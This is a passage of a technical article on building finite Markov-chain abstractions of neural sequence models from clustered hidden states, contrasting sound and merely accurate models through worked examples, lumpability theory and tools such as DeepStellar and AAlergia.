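# Estimated Markov chains and sound abstractions of neural sequence models

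## Sequence models, finite abstractions and what soundness means

A neural sequence model is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a series of sensor readings, element by element. Language models are now the best-known kind. The classic kind is the recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers from each element to the next. This vector can take far too many values to list, so a common approach is to analyse a finite abstraction instead. This is a small model with perhaps a few dozen states, each standing for a region of the network's internal values. People hope that what they learn from the small model applies to the network.

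Whether a proof about the small model also applies to the network depends on how the model was built. One method runs the network on data, groups the internal vectors that occur, and counts how often one group follows another. This gives a Markov chain that describes how the network typically behaves on similar data. The other method uses the network's weights to compute a model that includes everything the network could do on any permitted input. The Markov chain takes little computation to build and is often accurate on average, but a statement can be true of it and false of the network. Proofs about the computed model do carry over to the network, but the model may include so much behaviour the network never shows that little can be proved.

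### The network as a fixed function

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a simple recurrent network by two layers and a starting vector. The vector that the network carries along is its hidden state. At step $t$ the first layer combines the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ with the current input $x_t$ to give the next hidden state, and the second layer turns that into an output:

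$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b), \qquad y_t = g(V h_t + c)$$

Training fixes the matrices $W, U, V$ and the vectors $b, c$. $f$ and $g$ are activation functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After training, the same hidden state and input always give the same next hidden state. Bollig therefore treats the network as an automaton with infinitely many states, whose states are vectors and whose transition function $\delta(h, x)$ gives the next state. Du, Xie and colleagues (2019) write the update more generally as $(s_{i+1}, y_i) = f(s_i, x_i)$ in *DeepStellar*, a framework for testing recurrent networks. This form also fits the more elaborate designs that engineers use in practice.

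A network with a single neuron is enough to show most of what follows. Let its input be 0 or 1, let its hidden state start at 0, and let the update be

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac12 h_{t-1} + x_t - \tfrac12\right).$$

An input of 1 moves the hidden state halfway towards 1, and an input of 0 resets it to 0. After $n$ consecutive 1s the hidden state is $1 - 2^{-n}$, so even this network has infinitely many reachable hidden states. Suppose the output layer raises an alarm when the hidden state reaches $1023/1024$, which takes ten 1s in a row.

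### Where the probability comes from

The update is deterministic, so probability usually enters through the inputs. If a fair coin supplies the 0s and 1s, the hidden state is random, and the network raises the alarm at the tenth step with probability $1/1024$. This probability depends on both the network and the coin. If the coin instead lands on 1 nine times in ten, the same network raises the alarm at the tenth step with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35.

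Probability can also enter through the outputs. Many networks end in a softmax layer, which turns a vector of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Bollig notes that these numbers can be read as the probabilities of each possible next letter. To generate text, a language model computes a distribution over tokens (words or pieces of words). A separate step then draws one token at random and adds it to the input for the next round. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the text so far takes the place of the hidden state. The network is still a fixed function, and the draw happens outside it. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes the draw, because the program then always picks the most probable token.

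Even that does not make a served language model repeatable in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the remaining variation to rounding, which makes the result of computer arithmetic depend on the order of operations. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The same batch always produces the same result, but a user can't control which other requests are in it. So although the mathematical network is a fixed function, the served model is only approximately one.

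### Cells, chains and model checking

The first step in getting a finite model is to partition the space of hidden states. A partition is a collection of sets, called cells, that cover the space and do not overlap (Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2025, *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators*). For the alarm network, one partition has the cells "low" (below $1/2$), "middle" (from $1/2$ up to but not including $1023/1024$) and "alarm" (from $1023/1024$ to 1).

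A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state. With a fair coin, the number of consecutive 1s so far, capped at ten, is a Markov chain. From each count, it goes up by one (or stays at ten) with probability $1/2$ and falls to zero with probability $1/2$. The sequence of cells is not a Markov chain. The alarm cannot come next from a hidden state of $1/2$, but it comes next half the time from $511/512$, so there is no single probability of moving from "middle" to "alarm" (the partition is not "lumpable"). Banse and colleagues point out that this is usually the case.

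In a Markov decision process (MDP), each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines a Markov chain as the special case with one action per state. If someone chooses before each toss between the fair coin and the coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, the probability of an alarm at the tenth step depends on those choices, with a minimum of $1/1024$ and a maximum of about 0.35. In security work, the choices typically represent an adversary's possible actions, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025). For a sequence model, the obvious candidate for the adversary is whoever supplies the input.

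Model checking uses an algorithm to determine whether a model has a property written in a formal language. For probabilistic models, the language is a temporal logic, which can express what happens eventually, always or within some number of steps. Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish qualitative properties, such as "consensus is eventually established with probability 1", from quantitative ones. A slightly different distinction is useful for sequence models.

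Answering "Can the network ever do X?" doesn't require probabilities. On a finite model, the algorithm starts from the initial state, follows every possible transition until it finds no new states, and checks whether X occurs in any state it found. Safety properties are of this type. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes them as never getting to a bad state.

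"How probable is X within $k$ steps?" does need probabilities, and so it needs an assumption about the inputs. The logic PCTL, whose syntax *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (2017) sets out, has an operator for "until, within $k$ steps". The formula

$$\mathbb{P}_{\le 0.01}\left[\,\text{true}\ U^{\le 20}\ \text{alarm}\,\right]$$

means that the alarm goes off within 20 steps with probability at most 0.01. To check it on a Markov chain, let $p_k(s)$ be the probability of reaching X from state $s$ within $k$ steps. If $s$ is already in X, this is 1. For every other state, $p_0(s) = 0$ and

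$$p_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s, s')\, p_{k-1}(s').$$

For an MDP, one takes the maximum or minimum over the actions at each step. On the chain that counts consecutive 1s, the probability of an alarm within 20 fair tosses is $12/2048$, or about 0.006, so the formula holds.

The two questions can have different answers, because an input that never occurs under the assumed distribution does not affect the answer to the second but still counts for the first if somebody could type it in.

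Both questions are easy to answer for a small finite model, but the first has no general solution for the network itself. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary recurrent network with ReLU in its hidden layer and a finite input alphabet, whether any input string gets a score of at least $1/2$. The proof shows that such networks can simulate every probabilistic finite automaton, a finite machine with random transitions for which the same question was already known to be undecidable. If the input length is bounded, one can unroll the network, as Albarghouthi describes, into a network without loops that has one copy of the update per step. For ReLU networks without loops, deciding whether some input in a given range leads to an output in a given range is NP-complete, so an algorithm exists, but every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. These limits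 are the basic reason for analysing an abstraction instead of the network itself.

### Soundness and accuracy

An abstraction is sound if it covers every behaviour of the original. Albarghouthi gives the definition for a function $f$ and an abstract version $f^a$ that works on whole intervals of inputs: for every interval $[l, u]$ and every $x$ in it,

$$f(x) \in f^a([l, u]).$$

Since $f^a([l,u])$ contains every real output, any property shared by everything in it also holds for every real output. If the check fails, *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) calls the verification "inconclusive", because the offending value might be a real output or an artefact of the abstraction. This kind of soundness supports only claims about all runs, so a run of the abstraction that ends in an alarm doesn't show that the network has one.

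Accuracy measures how close the model's numbers are to the network's, on average, over some body of data. A model can be very accurate and still be unsound. Suppose someone estimates a three-cell Markov chain for the alarm network from 50 sequences of 20 fair tosses each, using observed frequencies as probabilities. There is about a 75% chance that none of the 50 sequences contains ten 1s in a row. In that case the estimated probability of moving from "middle" to "alarm" is exactly zero. The other estimates will mostly be close to the right values, and the chain will estimate well how much time the network spends in each cell. But a model checker run on this chain will report that the alarm can never go off, which is false because ten 1s in a row set it off.

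More data would fix this case but not the general problem, because some behaviours are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, and others occur only on inputs that the data source never produces.

The term "over-approximate" can obscure whether a model covers every run the network can produce or only the runs that were observed. Du and colleagues build their chain from recorded runs and write that the abstract model "over-approximates the observed traces". This is true because the model contains every recorded run as well as new combinations of recorded steps, but it is a much weaker guarantee than covering every possible run. It is enough for their purposes, which are measuring how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network and detecting inputs altered to fool it, because a missing transition there makes the measurement worse but doesn't produce a false proof.

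A sound model can fail in the opposite way. Suppose we keep the same three cells and draw an arrow from one to another whenever some input could move any hidden state in the first into the second. "Low" gets arrows to itself and to "middle", "middle" gets arrows to all three cells, and "alarm" gets arrows to itself and to "low". This model is sound, and it correctly leaves the alarm reachable. But it also allows the run low, middle, alarm, which sets off the alarm after two steps when the network needs ten. The statement "no alarm in the first nine steps" is therefore true of the network but can't be proved from this model. Refinement can fix this. If we split "middle" into nine cells at $3/4$, $7/8$ and so on, each 1 moves the model up by exactly one cell, and the statement can be proved. The refined model is larger, though, and for a network with hundreds of neurons it's much less obvious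 where to split the cells.

Sound numerical bounds become vague in a similar way. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that adds $x$ to $-x$ and so always outputs 0. For $x$ in $[0,1]$, interval arithmetic puts $-x$ in $[-1,0]$ and the sum in $[-1,1]$, because it ignores the link between the two terms. This bound is correct but too loose to show that the output stays below $1/2$. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes the usual trade-off between polyhedra, which can record such links and often give tighter results but require heavy computation, and intervals, which scale better but give looser bounds. Recurrent networks make the problem worse because approximation errors can pass through the recurrent connections and accumulate over time, as Lin and Hong (2026) note in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*.

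Soundness also depends on the arithmetic. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* points out that several well-known verification tools, including Reluplex and Planet, are strictly speaking unsound because they rely on floating-point solvers, and rounding can put a computed bound on the wrong side of the true value.

An abstraction can also be sound about probabilities, meaning that it gives a range certain to contain the true probability. Interval Markov models are built for this. In the alarm example, the three-cell arrow model gives almost no information about how often the alarm will go off in ordinary use, because it permits an alarm two steps after every reset. A thousand coin tosses can be used to estimate that frequency, but they can't reliably rule out an alarm in the first nine steps.

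## How a Markov chain is estimated from clustered hidden states

The testing framework DeepStellar turns a trained recurrent network into a Markov chain using only a record of the hidden states the network passes through while processing data, not its weights. Du and colleagues, who developed it, tried it on two versions of Mozilla's DeepSpeech speech recogniser and on two small networks that classify handwritten digits.

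### From recordings to frequencies

The first step is to run the training data through the network and save the hidden state after each element of the input. The sequence of states saved for one input is called a trace. Du and colleagues recorded traces for 193,284 audio clips and 60,000 images.

A hidden state in these networks consists of 128 to 4,096 numbers. Splitting the range of each number into just two intervals would give at least $2^{128}$ cells, far too many to use. DeepStellar therefore applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the recorded vectors vary most. It keeps the top $k$ directions (two, three or six in the experiments) and drops the rest, so hidden states that differ only in a dropped direction become indistinguishable.

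Next, DeepStellar divides the range between the smallest and largest recorded values in each remaining direction into $m$ equal intervals. This makes a grid of $m^k$ cells, many of which may contain no data. With three directions and ten intervals in each, the grid has 1,000 cells, and the traces of the older DeepSpeech version visited 595 of them.

The last step is counting. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded steps from cell $i$ to cell $j$, the estimated transition probability is the number of those steps divided by the number of all departures from cell $i$:

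$$\hat P_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_{l} n_{il}}$$

In an example from Du and colleagues, three traces contain four transitions from one cell, one to each of three other cells and one back to the same cell, so each transition gets probability $1/4$.

We can estimate a chain for the alarm network from the previous section in the same way. Suppose the recorded input is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The hidden state starts at 0 and then takes the values $1/2$, $3/4$, 0, $1/2$, 0, 0, $1/2$ and $3/4$. Of the four transitions from "low", three go to "middle" and one stays in "low". Of the four transitions from "middle", two go to "low" and two stay in "middle". The estimated probability of moving from "low" to "middle" is therefore $3/4$. If the inputs are fair coin flips, the true probability is $1/2$, and the difference is sampling error. The trace never reaches the "alarm" cell, so the estimated chain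 doesn't include it.

The choice of grid strongly affects the chain. Du and colleagues tried 13 grids, and the number of visited cells for the older DeepSpeech version ranged from 26 to 15.8 million. On the finest grid, one of the digit networks has 194,765 visited cells and 213,978 recorded transitions, or about 1.1 per cell. Many cells must then have only one recorded successor, which gets a probability of 1 whatever the network would do on other inputs, so the chain is close to a list of the training traces.

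### Clusters as letters instead of states

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, build a different probabilistic model from the same kind of recording. They group the hidden states with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest one. The clusters serve as letters of an alphabet, not as states of the model. Each trace becomes a word that spells out its sequence of clusters and ends with the input's label, such as "positive" for a film review.

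The AAlergia algorithm then learns a probabilistic automaton from these words. It first arranges them in a tree. Each node represents one history, which is the sequence of letters so far, and stores the number of traces that begin with it. Dong and colleagues give an example with 100 traces over the letters $a$ and $b$: 50 are $aa$, 20 are $ab$, 10 are $aba$, 10 are $b$, 6 are $bba$ and 4 are $bbb$. Eighty traces begin with $a$ and 50 of those continue with another $a$, so the probability of that step is $50/80 = 0.625$.

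The tree reproduces the data exactly and doesn't generalise, so AAlergia merges nodes. Two nodes $n$ and $n'$ can merge if their histories end in the same letter and every continuation $\pi$ is about equally likely from both:

$$|P(n,\pi) - P(n',\pi)| < \sqrt{\frac{6\epsilon \log F(n)}{F(n)}} + \sqrt{\frac{6\epsilon \log F(n')}{F(n')}}$$

Here $F$ is a node's count and $\epsilon$ is a constant that sets how readily nodes merge. The tolerance shrinks as the counts grow, because a difference between two well-sampled nodes is less likely to be due to chance.

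The same 100 traces show why this differs from using clusters as states. They visit $b$ 64 times, and $a$ comes next after 16 of those visits. A model with one state for $b$ would therefore have a single frequency of $1/4$. But $a$ follows the history $ab$ 10 times out of 30, the history $b$ 0 times out of 20, and the history $bb$ 6 times out of 10. With a strict enough tolerance and enough data, AAlergia would keep these histories as separate states, even though all three end in the same cluster. In DeepStellar a cell is always one state, which is why Dong and colleagues describe their approach as fundamentally different.

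However, the automaton can get large. For a network trained on IMDB film reviews, two clusters gave an automaton with 5 states, four gave 46 and ten gave 1,505. More clusters don't always produce more states. For a network that checks whether parentheses balance, the automaton shrank from 26 states to 13 as the number of clusters rose from six to ten. The merging is also still a statistical judgement, because histories that look alike in the recorded data may have different futures on unrecorded inputs.

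### What the frequencies converge to

More data makes the frequencies settle down, but the values they settle on depend on the data as well as on the network. Chemists have studied this closely, because they build the same kind of chain from simulations of molecules, under the name "Markov state model". Thiede, Giannakis and colleagues (2018), in *Galerkin Approximation of Dynamical Quantities using Trajectory Data*, write out the quantity that the counts estimate. In the notation of hidden states it is

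$$P_{ij} = \frac{\int_{C_i} p(h, C_j)\,\mu(dh)}{\mu(C_i)}$$

where $C_i$ is a cell, $p(h, C_j)$ is the probability that the next hidden state lies in $C_j$ when the current one is $h$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of the recorded hidden states. In words, $P_{ij}$ is the share of visits to cell $i$ that lead to cell $j$, and each part of the cell counts in proportion to how often the data visit it.

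The alarm network shows how much the weighting can matter. Suppose the training data are sequences of nine fair tosses. None of them can set off the alarm, so the frequency of moving from "middle" to "alarm" is 0 however many sequences there are. Now suppose the sequences are very long, with the network, the coin and the cells unchanged. The network can enter "alarm" only from the hidden state $511/512$, which accounts for one in 511 visits to "middle", and it does so half the time from there. The frequency therefore converges to $1/1022$.

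*Markov State Models from short non-Equilibrium Simulations* (Nüske, Wu and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same effect in chemistry. It works out what the counts tend to with infinitely many simulations of limited length, and shows that the result depends on the distribution the simulations sample. In one example, a particle moves between two valleys of an energy landscape, and 90% of the simulations start in the same valley. When the recorded positions are close together in time, a two-cell chain gives a badly wrong estimate of how much time the particle spends in each valley in the long run. A five-cell chain is much more accurate. The paper also derives a correction, but it relies on the molecule having a single equilibrium that sufficiently long simulations would reach. A network that starts afresh with every sentence has no obvious equivalent of this equilibrium, so it's unclear what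 the frequencies should be corrected towards.

In dynamical systems, this construction is known as Ulam's method, which *Chaotic fields out of equilibrium are observable independent* (2024) traces to work Stanisław Ulam published in 1960. It is usually used to approximate the Perron–Frobenius operator, which turns the distribution of a system's states at one moment into the distribution one step later. *On the numerical approximation of the Perron–Frobenius and Koopman operator* (Klus, Koltai and Schütte, 2015) describes dividing the space into boxes, picking many random test points in each box, applying one step of the system to them and counting the share that lands in each other box.

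Ulam's method, in that form, places test points in every box, including boxes that an ordinary run seldom enters, while DeepStellar has points only where the training data went. With test points spread evenly over "middle" and a fair coin for the input, Ulam's method happens to give $1/1022$ for the alarm network, which the nine-toss recordings miss entirely. It does so by using hidden states that the network never reaches, such as $0.9985$. Placing points everywhere is practical only in a few dimensions, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension. Klus and colleagues show that a few long runs can also supply the counts, but warn that where the runs start strongly affects whether the result captures the full dynamics.

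According to *Discretization of transfer operators using a sparse hierarchical tensor basis* (2008), Ulam conjectured that if the system has only one long-run distribution, the chain's long-run distribution converges to it as the boxes shrink. Even where this holds, it concerns only averages, and the chain can still be missing a rare transition.

### Covering the observed runs

DeepStellar's model "over-approximates the observed traces" only in the sense that it contains every recorded run plus new combinations of recorded steps. New combinations arise wherever two traces pass through the same cell, because the chain can follow one trace up to that cell and the other from there on.

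These extra paths let the model produce runs that aren't in the data, but the model still doesn't cover the network. The chain from nine-toss recordings allows a run that stays in "middle" for 20 steps, although the network can stay there for at most nine before a further 1 sets off the alarm. The chain also leaves out the alarm, which the network can reach. The three-cell arrow model in the previous section does cover the network, but drawing its arrows required knowing the update rule, because recordings alone can't show that a missing transition is impossible.

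The chain has no states for cells that no training image visited, and so no probabilities for what happens there. Du and colleagues found that altered images can enter such cells. They altered images of digits by rotating them, adding noise or changing them in other ways, and kept the alterations that led to new cells or transitions. Of the unvisited cells within three grid steps of a visited one, the 100 images they began with entered none, while the altered images entered 2.0% for one digit network and 1.2% for the other.

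*DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the framework by mostly the same researchers, makes the same claim about observed traces. It uses the same grid but builds a Markov decision process, in which the choices stand for groups of similar inputs. This avoids blending all inputs into one set of probabilities, but the model still omits any step that never occurred in the recordings.

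### What the models were shown to do

DeepStellar's main results concern detecting adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. The detector compares an input's trace with the traces of reference inputs that should look similar. For a digit, the references are training images with the label that the network predicted. For speech, the reference is the network's transcript read aloud by a text-to-speech program. The similarity of two traces is the number of cells (or transitions) that both visit, divided by the number that at least one visits. A low similarity suggests that the input is adversarial.

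Du and colleagues report AUROC values of 97% for images and 89% for speech. AUROC measures how often a detector ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. Both figures are the best results among 13 grids, and the 97% is for one of three attack methods (the best results for the other two are about 93%). On the finest grids, the speech detector scores exactly 50%. The similarity measure uses only which cells and transitions a trace visits, so the detector would work just as well without the chain's probabilities. Its success is evidence that the grid captures something useful about the network, but not that the estimated frequencies are right.

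Dong and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the automaton and the network give the same label. Their automata averaged 94% on a set of simple artificial grammars, 85% on balanced parentheses, 89% on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 96% on IMDB reviews. An older method that keeps only the most frequent transition from each cluster scored 64%, 55%, 64% and 62% on the same tasks. The improvement is large, but high fidelity is easier to reach because the automaton takes as input the sequence of clusters that the network went through while processing a review, rather than the review itself. That sequence includes the cluster of the final hidden state, from which the network computes its label.

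Dong and colleagues' own detector for adversarial texts does use the automaton's probabilities. It flags a text when the automaton gives the network's label only a narrow lead over the alternatives, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.85 on Rotten Tomatoes and 0.93 on IMDB. All of these results are empirical, and neither group proves anything about inputs outside its test sets.

### Successors since 2023

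Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language work, but the method is still used. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) displays clustered hidden states as a diagram for debugging. In a study with 28 programmers, those who used DeepSeer identified the causes of a network's mistakes more accurately than those who used LIME, a popular explanation tool. Other successors include MARBLE, which analyses robustness, and LUNA, which extended the approach to language models.

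*ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2025) uses a Markov chain to screen language model prompts and responses. It records activations from a middle layer after each token, reduces them to eight dimensions, groups them into 32 clusters and counts transitions between clusters on safe text only. A text scores well if its last few clusters and the transitions between them are common in safe text. On six open models of about 7 billion parameters each, the average AUROC was 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for whole conversations. Using the clusters without the transitions lowered the prompt average to 0.920. On harmful inputs from other datasets, the average accuracy was 0.87, but it was only 0.53 for Koala, one of the six models.

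*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies the recipe to language-model agents. It clusters the steps of recorded runs, such as planning or calling a tool, and estimates how likely an agent is to succeed within a given number of steps. Unlike DeepStellar, it tests whether a chain fits the data, and it adds one to every count so that no transition gets probability zero. On seven controlled sets of traces, the predicted success rates were within 0.053 of the rates in the held-out half of the data. The paper leaves raw traces from real agent benchmarks for future work. Adding one to each count avoids false zeros, but the probabilities that replace them carry little information about the system. In the eight-toss example above, it would change the probability of moving from "middle" to "alarm" from 0 to $1/7$.

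Nobody can check the estimated probabilities in these applications, because the true ones are unknown. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) avoids this problem by training small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states are invisible but emit a visible symbol at each step. It then clusters the transformers' activations, counts transitions between clusters and compares the result with the true transition matrix, using KL divergence, an error measure that is 0 for a perfect match. When the symbols identified the states fairly clearly, the error was 0.114, compared with 0.379 for shuffled cluster labels. When the symbols revealed little about the states, the error was 0.360, compared with 0.367 for shuffled labels. In this second case, the counts recovered essentially nothing about the true transitions, even though the transformers predicted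 the next symbol almost as well as possible in both cases.

In the easy case, an untrained transformer with random weights had an error of 0.120, about the same as the trained one. The transition structure was already in the input, and the random network preserved enough of it for clustering to recover. Training clearly helped only at medium difficulty, where the error was 0.221 with training and 0.271 without. An accurate chain can therefore describe a network's input data more than anything the network has learned.

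## Why the clustered process is usually not a Markov chain

An estimated chain can give wrong answers even when its sampling error is negligible, because it predicts the next cell from the current cell alone. In the real network the earlier cells usually matter too, since they carry information about where in the current cell the hidden state lies. Ignoring them causes aggregation error, which more data of the same kind doesn't reduce.

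### Strong and weak lumpability

Merging the states of a Markov chain does no harm if all the states in a cell behave alike. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell coined the term "lumpability" for this, according to Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*. A partition is strongly lumpable if any two states in the same cell have the same probability of moving to each cell:

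$$p(h, C_j) = p(h', C_j) \quad \text{for all } h, h' \in C_i \text{ and all } i, j$$

As before, $p(h, C_j)$ is the probability that the next state lies in cell $C_j$ when the current state is $h$. If the condition holds, the sequence of cells is a Markov chain however the system starts. A partition is weakly lumpable if the sequence of cells is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. (On its own, "lumpable" means strongly lumpable here.)

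*Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (Crane, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2024) discusses a card shuffle that shows the difference. Someone repeatedly moves the top card of an $n$-card deck to a random position, and an observer sees only which card is on top. After each move, the same card is still on top with probability $1/n$, and otherwise the second card replaces it. The next top card therefore depends on the hidden second card, so the partition by top card is not strongly lumpable. But if the deck starts in a uniformly random order, the cards below the top stay in random order whatever the observer has seen. Every card is then equally likely to be on top next, so the sequence of top cards is a Markov chain.

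Weak lumpability helps little with a neural network. Training fixes the network's starting vector, so nobody can choose one that makes the chain correct. Also, a probability that is right only on average over a cell may be wrong for a particular hidden state in it.

Strong lumpability requires exact equalities between probabilities, so it's rare. Geiger and Temmel cite a proof by Leonid Gurvits and James Ledoux that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense" among all Markov chains. An arbitrarily small change to the transition probabilities can therefore destroy the property.

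Counting transitions between cells produces a Markov chain even if the partition is not lumpable. In *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck*, Geiger, Petrov and colleagues (2013) distinguish the "projection", the actual sequence of cells, from the "aggregation", a Markov chain on the same cells. If the original system is in its long-run equilibrium, the observed transition frequencies converge to those of the aggregation closest to the projection, measured by KL divergence per step, but even that chain may approximate the projection poorly.

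### Networks without random input

Suppose a network receives the same input at every step, or generates text at temperature zero and feeds it back to itself. The next hidden state is then a fixed function $F(h)$ of the current state $h$, and $p(h, C_j)$ is 1 if $F(h)$ lies in $C_j$ and 0 otherwise. A partition is lumpable only if $p(h, C_j)$ is the same for every $h$ in a cell, so $F$ must send each cell into a single cell. Every transition probability of a lumpable partition is therefore 0 or 1. If the estimated chain contains a probability strictly between 0 and 1, two hidden states in the same cell went to different cells, and the partition is not lumpable.

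Crane and colleagues illustrate the deterministic case with another shuffle, which always moves the bottom card to the top. If a queen, a jack and an ace start in random order, each card appears on top once before any card returns. After a queen and then a jack, the third card must be the ace. But the observed frequencies after a jack are $1/2$ for the queen and $1/2$ for the ace, so the estimated chain allows the sequence queen, jack, queen.

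Occasionally, a random start makes fractional probabilities correct. For example, suppose a rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, and the cells are the lower and upper halves of the interval. If the first number is uniformly random, the sequence of cells has the same statistics as a series of fair coin tosses. But a network that starts from the same vector every time and gets no random input goes through the same cells in every run.

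### Networks with random input

Now let each input symbol $x$ occur with probability $q(x)$, independently of the past. The hidden state is then a Markov chain, and the probability of moving from $h$ to cell $C_j$ is the total probability of the symbols that take it there:

$$p(h, C_j) = \sum_{x\,:\,\delta(h,x) \in C_j} q(x)$$

The partition is lumpable for every choice of $q$ if each symbol sends each cell into a single cell, as in a finite automaton.

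A partition can also be lumpable for one input distribution but not another. Suppose a cell contains two hidden states. From the first, a 0 leads to cell $A$ and a 1 to cell $B$. From the second, a 0 leads to $B$ and a 1 to $A$. If the inputs are flips of a fair coin, both states move to $A$ with probability $1/2$. If the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, the first state moves to $A$ with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.9. A chain that was exactly right for training data from the fair coin would be wrong for data from the biased one, even though the network and the cells haven't changed.

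Text and speech are harder, because each word or sound depends on earlier ones. For example, a network with two hidden states, each in its own cell, can record whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. If the input repeats its previous symbol nine times in ten, 0s and 1s are equally common, so the network switches state in half of all steps and the estimated chain has a switching probability of $1/2$. But the network switches only when it reads a 1, so the probability of a switch is 0.9 right after another switch and 0.1 right after a step without one. The chain puts the probability of three switches in a row at 0.125, while the true value is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$, or about 0.41.

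In this example, the hidden state itself is not a Markov chain, so even the finest partition, which merges no states, does not produce one. To get a Markov chain, one would have to combine the hidden state with whatever else the next input depends on, which for human text could be everything written so far. The speech and text used to estimate the chains of DeepStellar and ReGA are inputs of this kind. When a recurrent language model generates its own text, its hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token, so the hidden state is a Markov chain. The only remaining question is then whether the cells are lumpable.

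### A counter that errs in both directions

In this example, the inputs are independent and the data is unlimited, so all the inaccuracy comes from merging states. A network has hidden states $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ and an error state, and it starts in $h_0$. Each token moves it one state forward with probability $1/2$ and otherwise leaves it where it is, so the third move forward takes it to the error state.

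Suppose that clustering puts $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ into one cell, "running", and that someone records many runs, each of which stops at the error. A run takes an average of two steps from each hidden state, so it takes an average of six steps from "running", including those that stay in the cell. Exactly one step in each run leads to the error, so the estimated probability of an error per step converges to $1/6$. The true probability is 0 from $h_0$ and $h_1$ and $1/2$ from $h_2$, and the average over the three states is $1/6$.

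In the chain, the probability of an error within $k$ steps is $1 - (5/6)^k$. In reality, the error occurs within $k$ steps if at least three of $k$ fair coin tosses come up heads.

| Steps | True probability of an error | Estimated chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.9998 | 0.97 |

The probability of an error within three steps is $1/8$ in the clustered process and $91/216$ in the chain, more than three times as high. For seven or more steps, the chain's probability is too low. The average time to the error is six steps in both cases, so checking only that average would not reveal these differences.

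These errors change the results of model checking. A model checker run on the chain would reject "the probability of an error within three steps is at most 0.2", which is true of the network, and confirm "the probability of an error within ten steps is at most 0.9", which is false. The chain overestimates the first probability and underestimates the second, so always adding a margin in one direction would not make it safe.

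The chain fails because the probability of an error depends on the time already spent in "running". If no error has occurred so far, the true probability of one is 0 at the first and second steps, $1/8$ at the third and $3/14$ at the fourth, and it keeps rising towards $1/2$. The chain uses $1/6$ at every step. No other constant would work either, because matching the true probability of an error within three steps requires about 0.04 per step, while matching it within ten steps requires about 0.25.

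Stopping the recordings earlier only changes which predictions are wrong. If every recording ends after three tokens, the frequency converges to $1/24$. The resulting chain gives a probability of 0.12 for an error within three steps, which is nearly right, but 0.35 for an error within ten steps, where the true probability is 0.95.

This partition is weakly lumpable because, if every run began in $h_2$, the hidden state would stay there until the error, and a chain with an error probability of $1/2$ per step would be exact. But the network starts in $h_0$. Giving each hidden state its own cell would solve the problem, and later sections cover models of the same counter that are sound without separate cells.

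### Spurious and missing words

Merging also affects which sequences of cells are possible. Banse, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems*, call a sequence of cells a "word". A word is spurious if the abstraction allows it but the system can't produce it, and missing if the system can produce it but the abstraction doesn't allow it.

Their example is a deterministic system with two cells, $a$ and $b$. Points in one of $a$'s two regions stay in that region forever, and points in the other jump to a line segment inside $b$. Points on the segment go back to $a$ at the next step, while points in the rest of $b$ stay in $b$. A trajectory that enters $b$ from $a$ therefore stays there for exactly one step.

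To build the chain, one draws random starting points and counts which cell follows which. Some points in $a$ stay and others move to $b$, so both transitions get a positive probability. The line segment has zero area, so a random point in $b$ has no chance of landing on it, and every sampled point in $b$ stays there. The chain therefore allows the word $abb$, which is spurious because the system always returns to $a$ after $ab$, and rules out $aba$, which the system produces.

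The two faults have different causes. Longer recordings would capture the return from the segment to $a$, so $aba$ would no longer be missing. The spurious word would remain, because the chain would still combine the arrival from $a$ with a stay in $b$ that belongs to other points. More generally, merging alone can't cause missing words if the recordings are unlimited and come from the inputs and starting points of interest, because every step of a word with positive probability eventually appears in the counts. Missing words come from transitions that the data never contained, such as the alarm in the nine-toss recordings. Using the last two cells as the state, instead of only the last one, repairs both faults in this example.

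A later example, from the 2025 paper by Banse and colleagues, shows that noise at every step doesn't prevent the problem. A point moves around a circle according to

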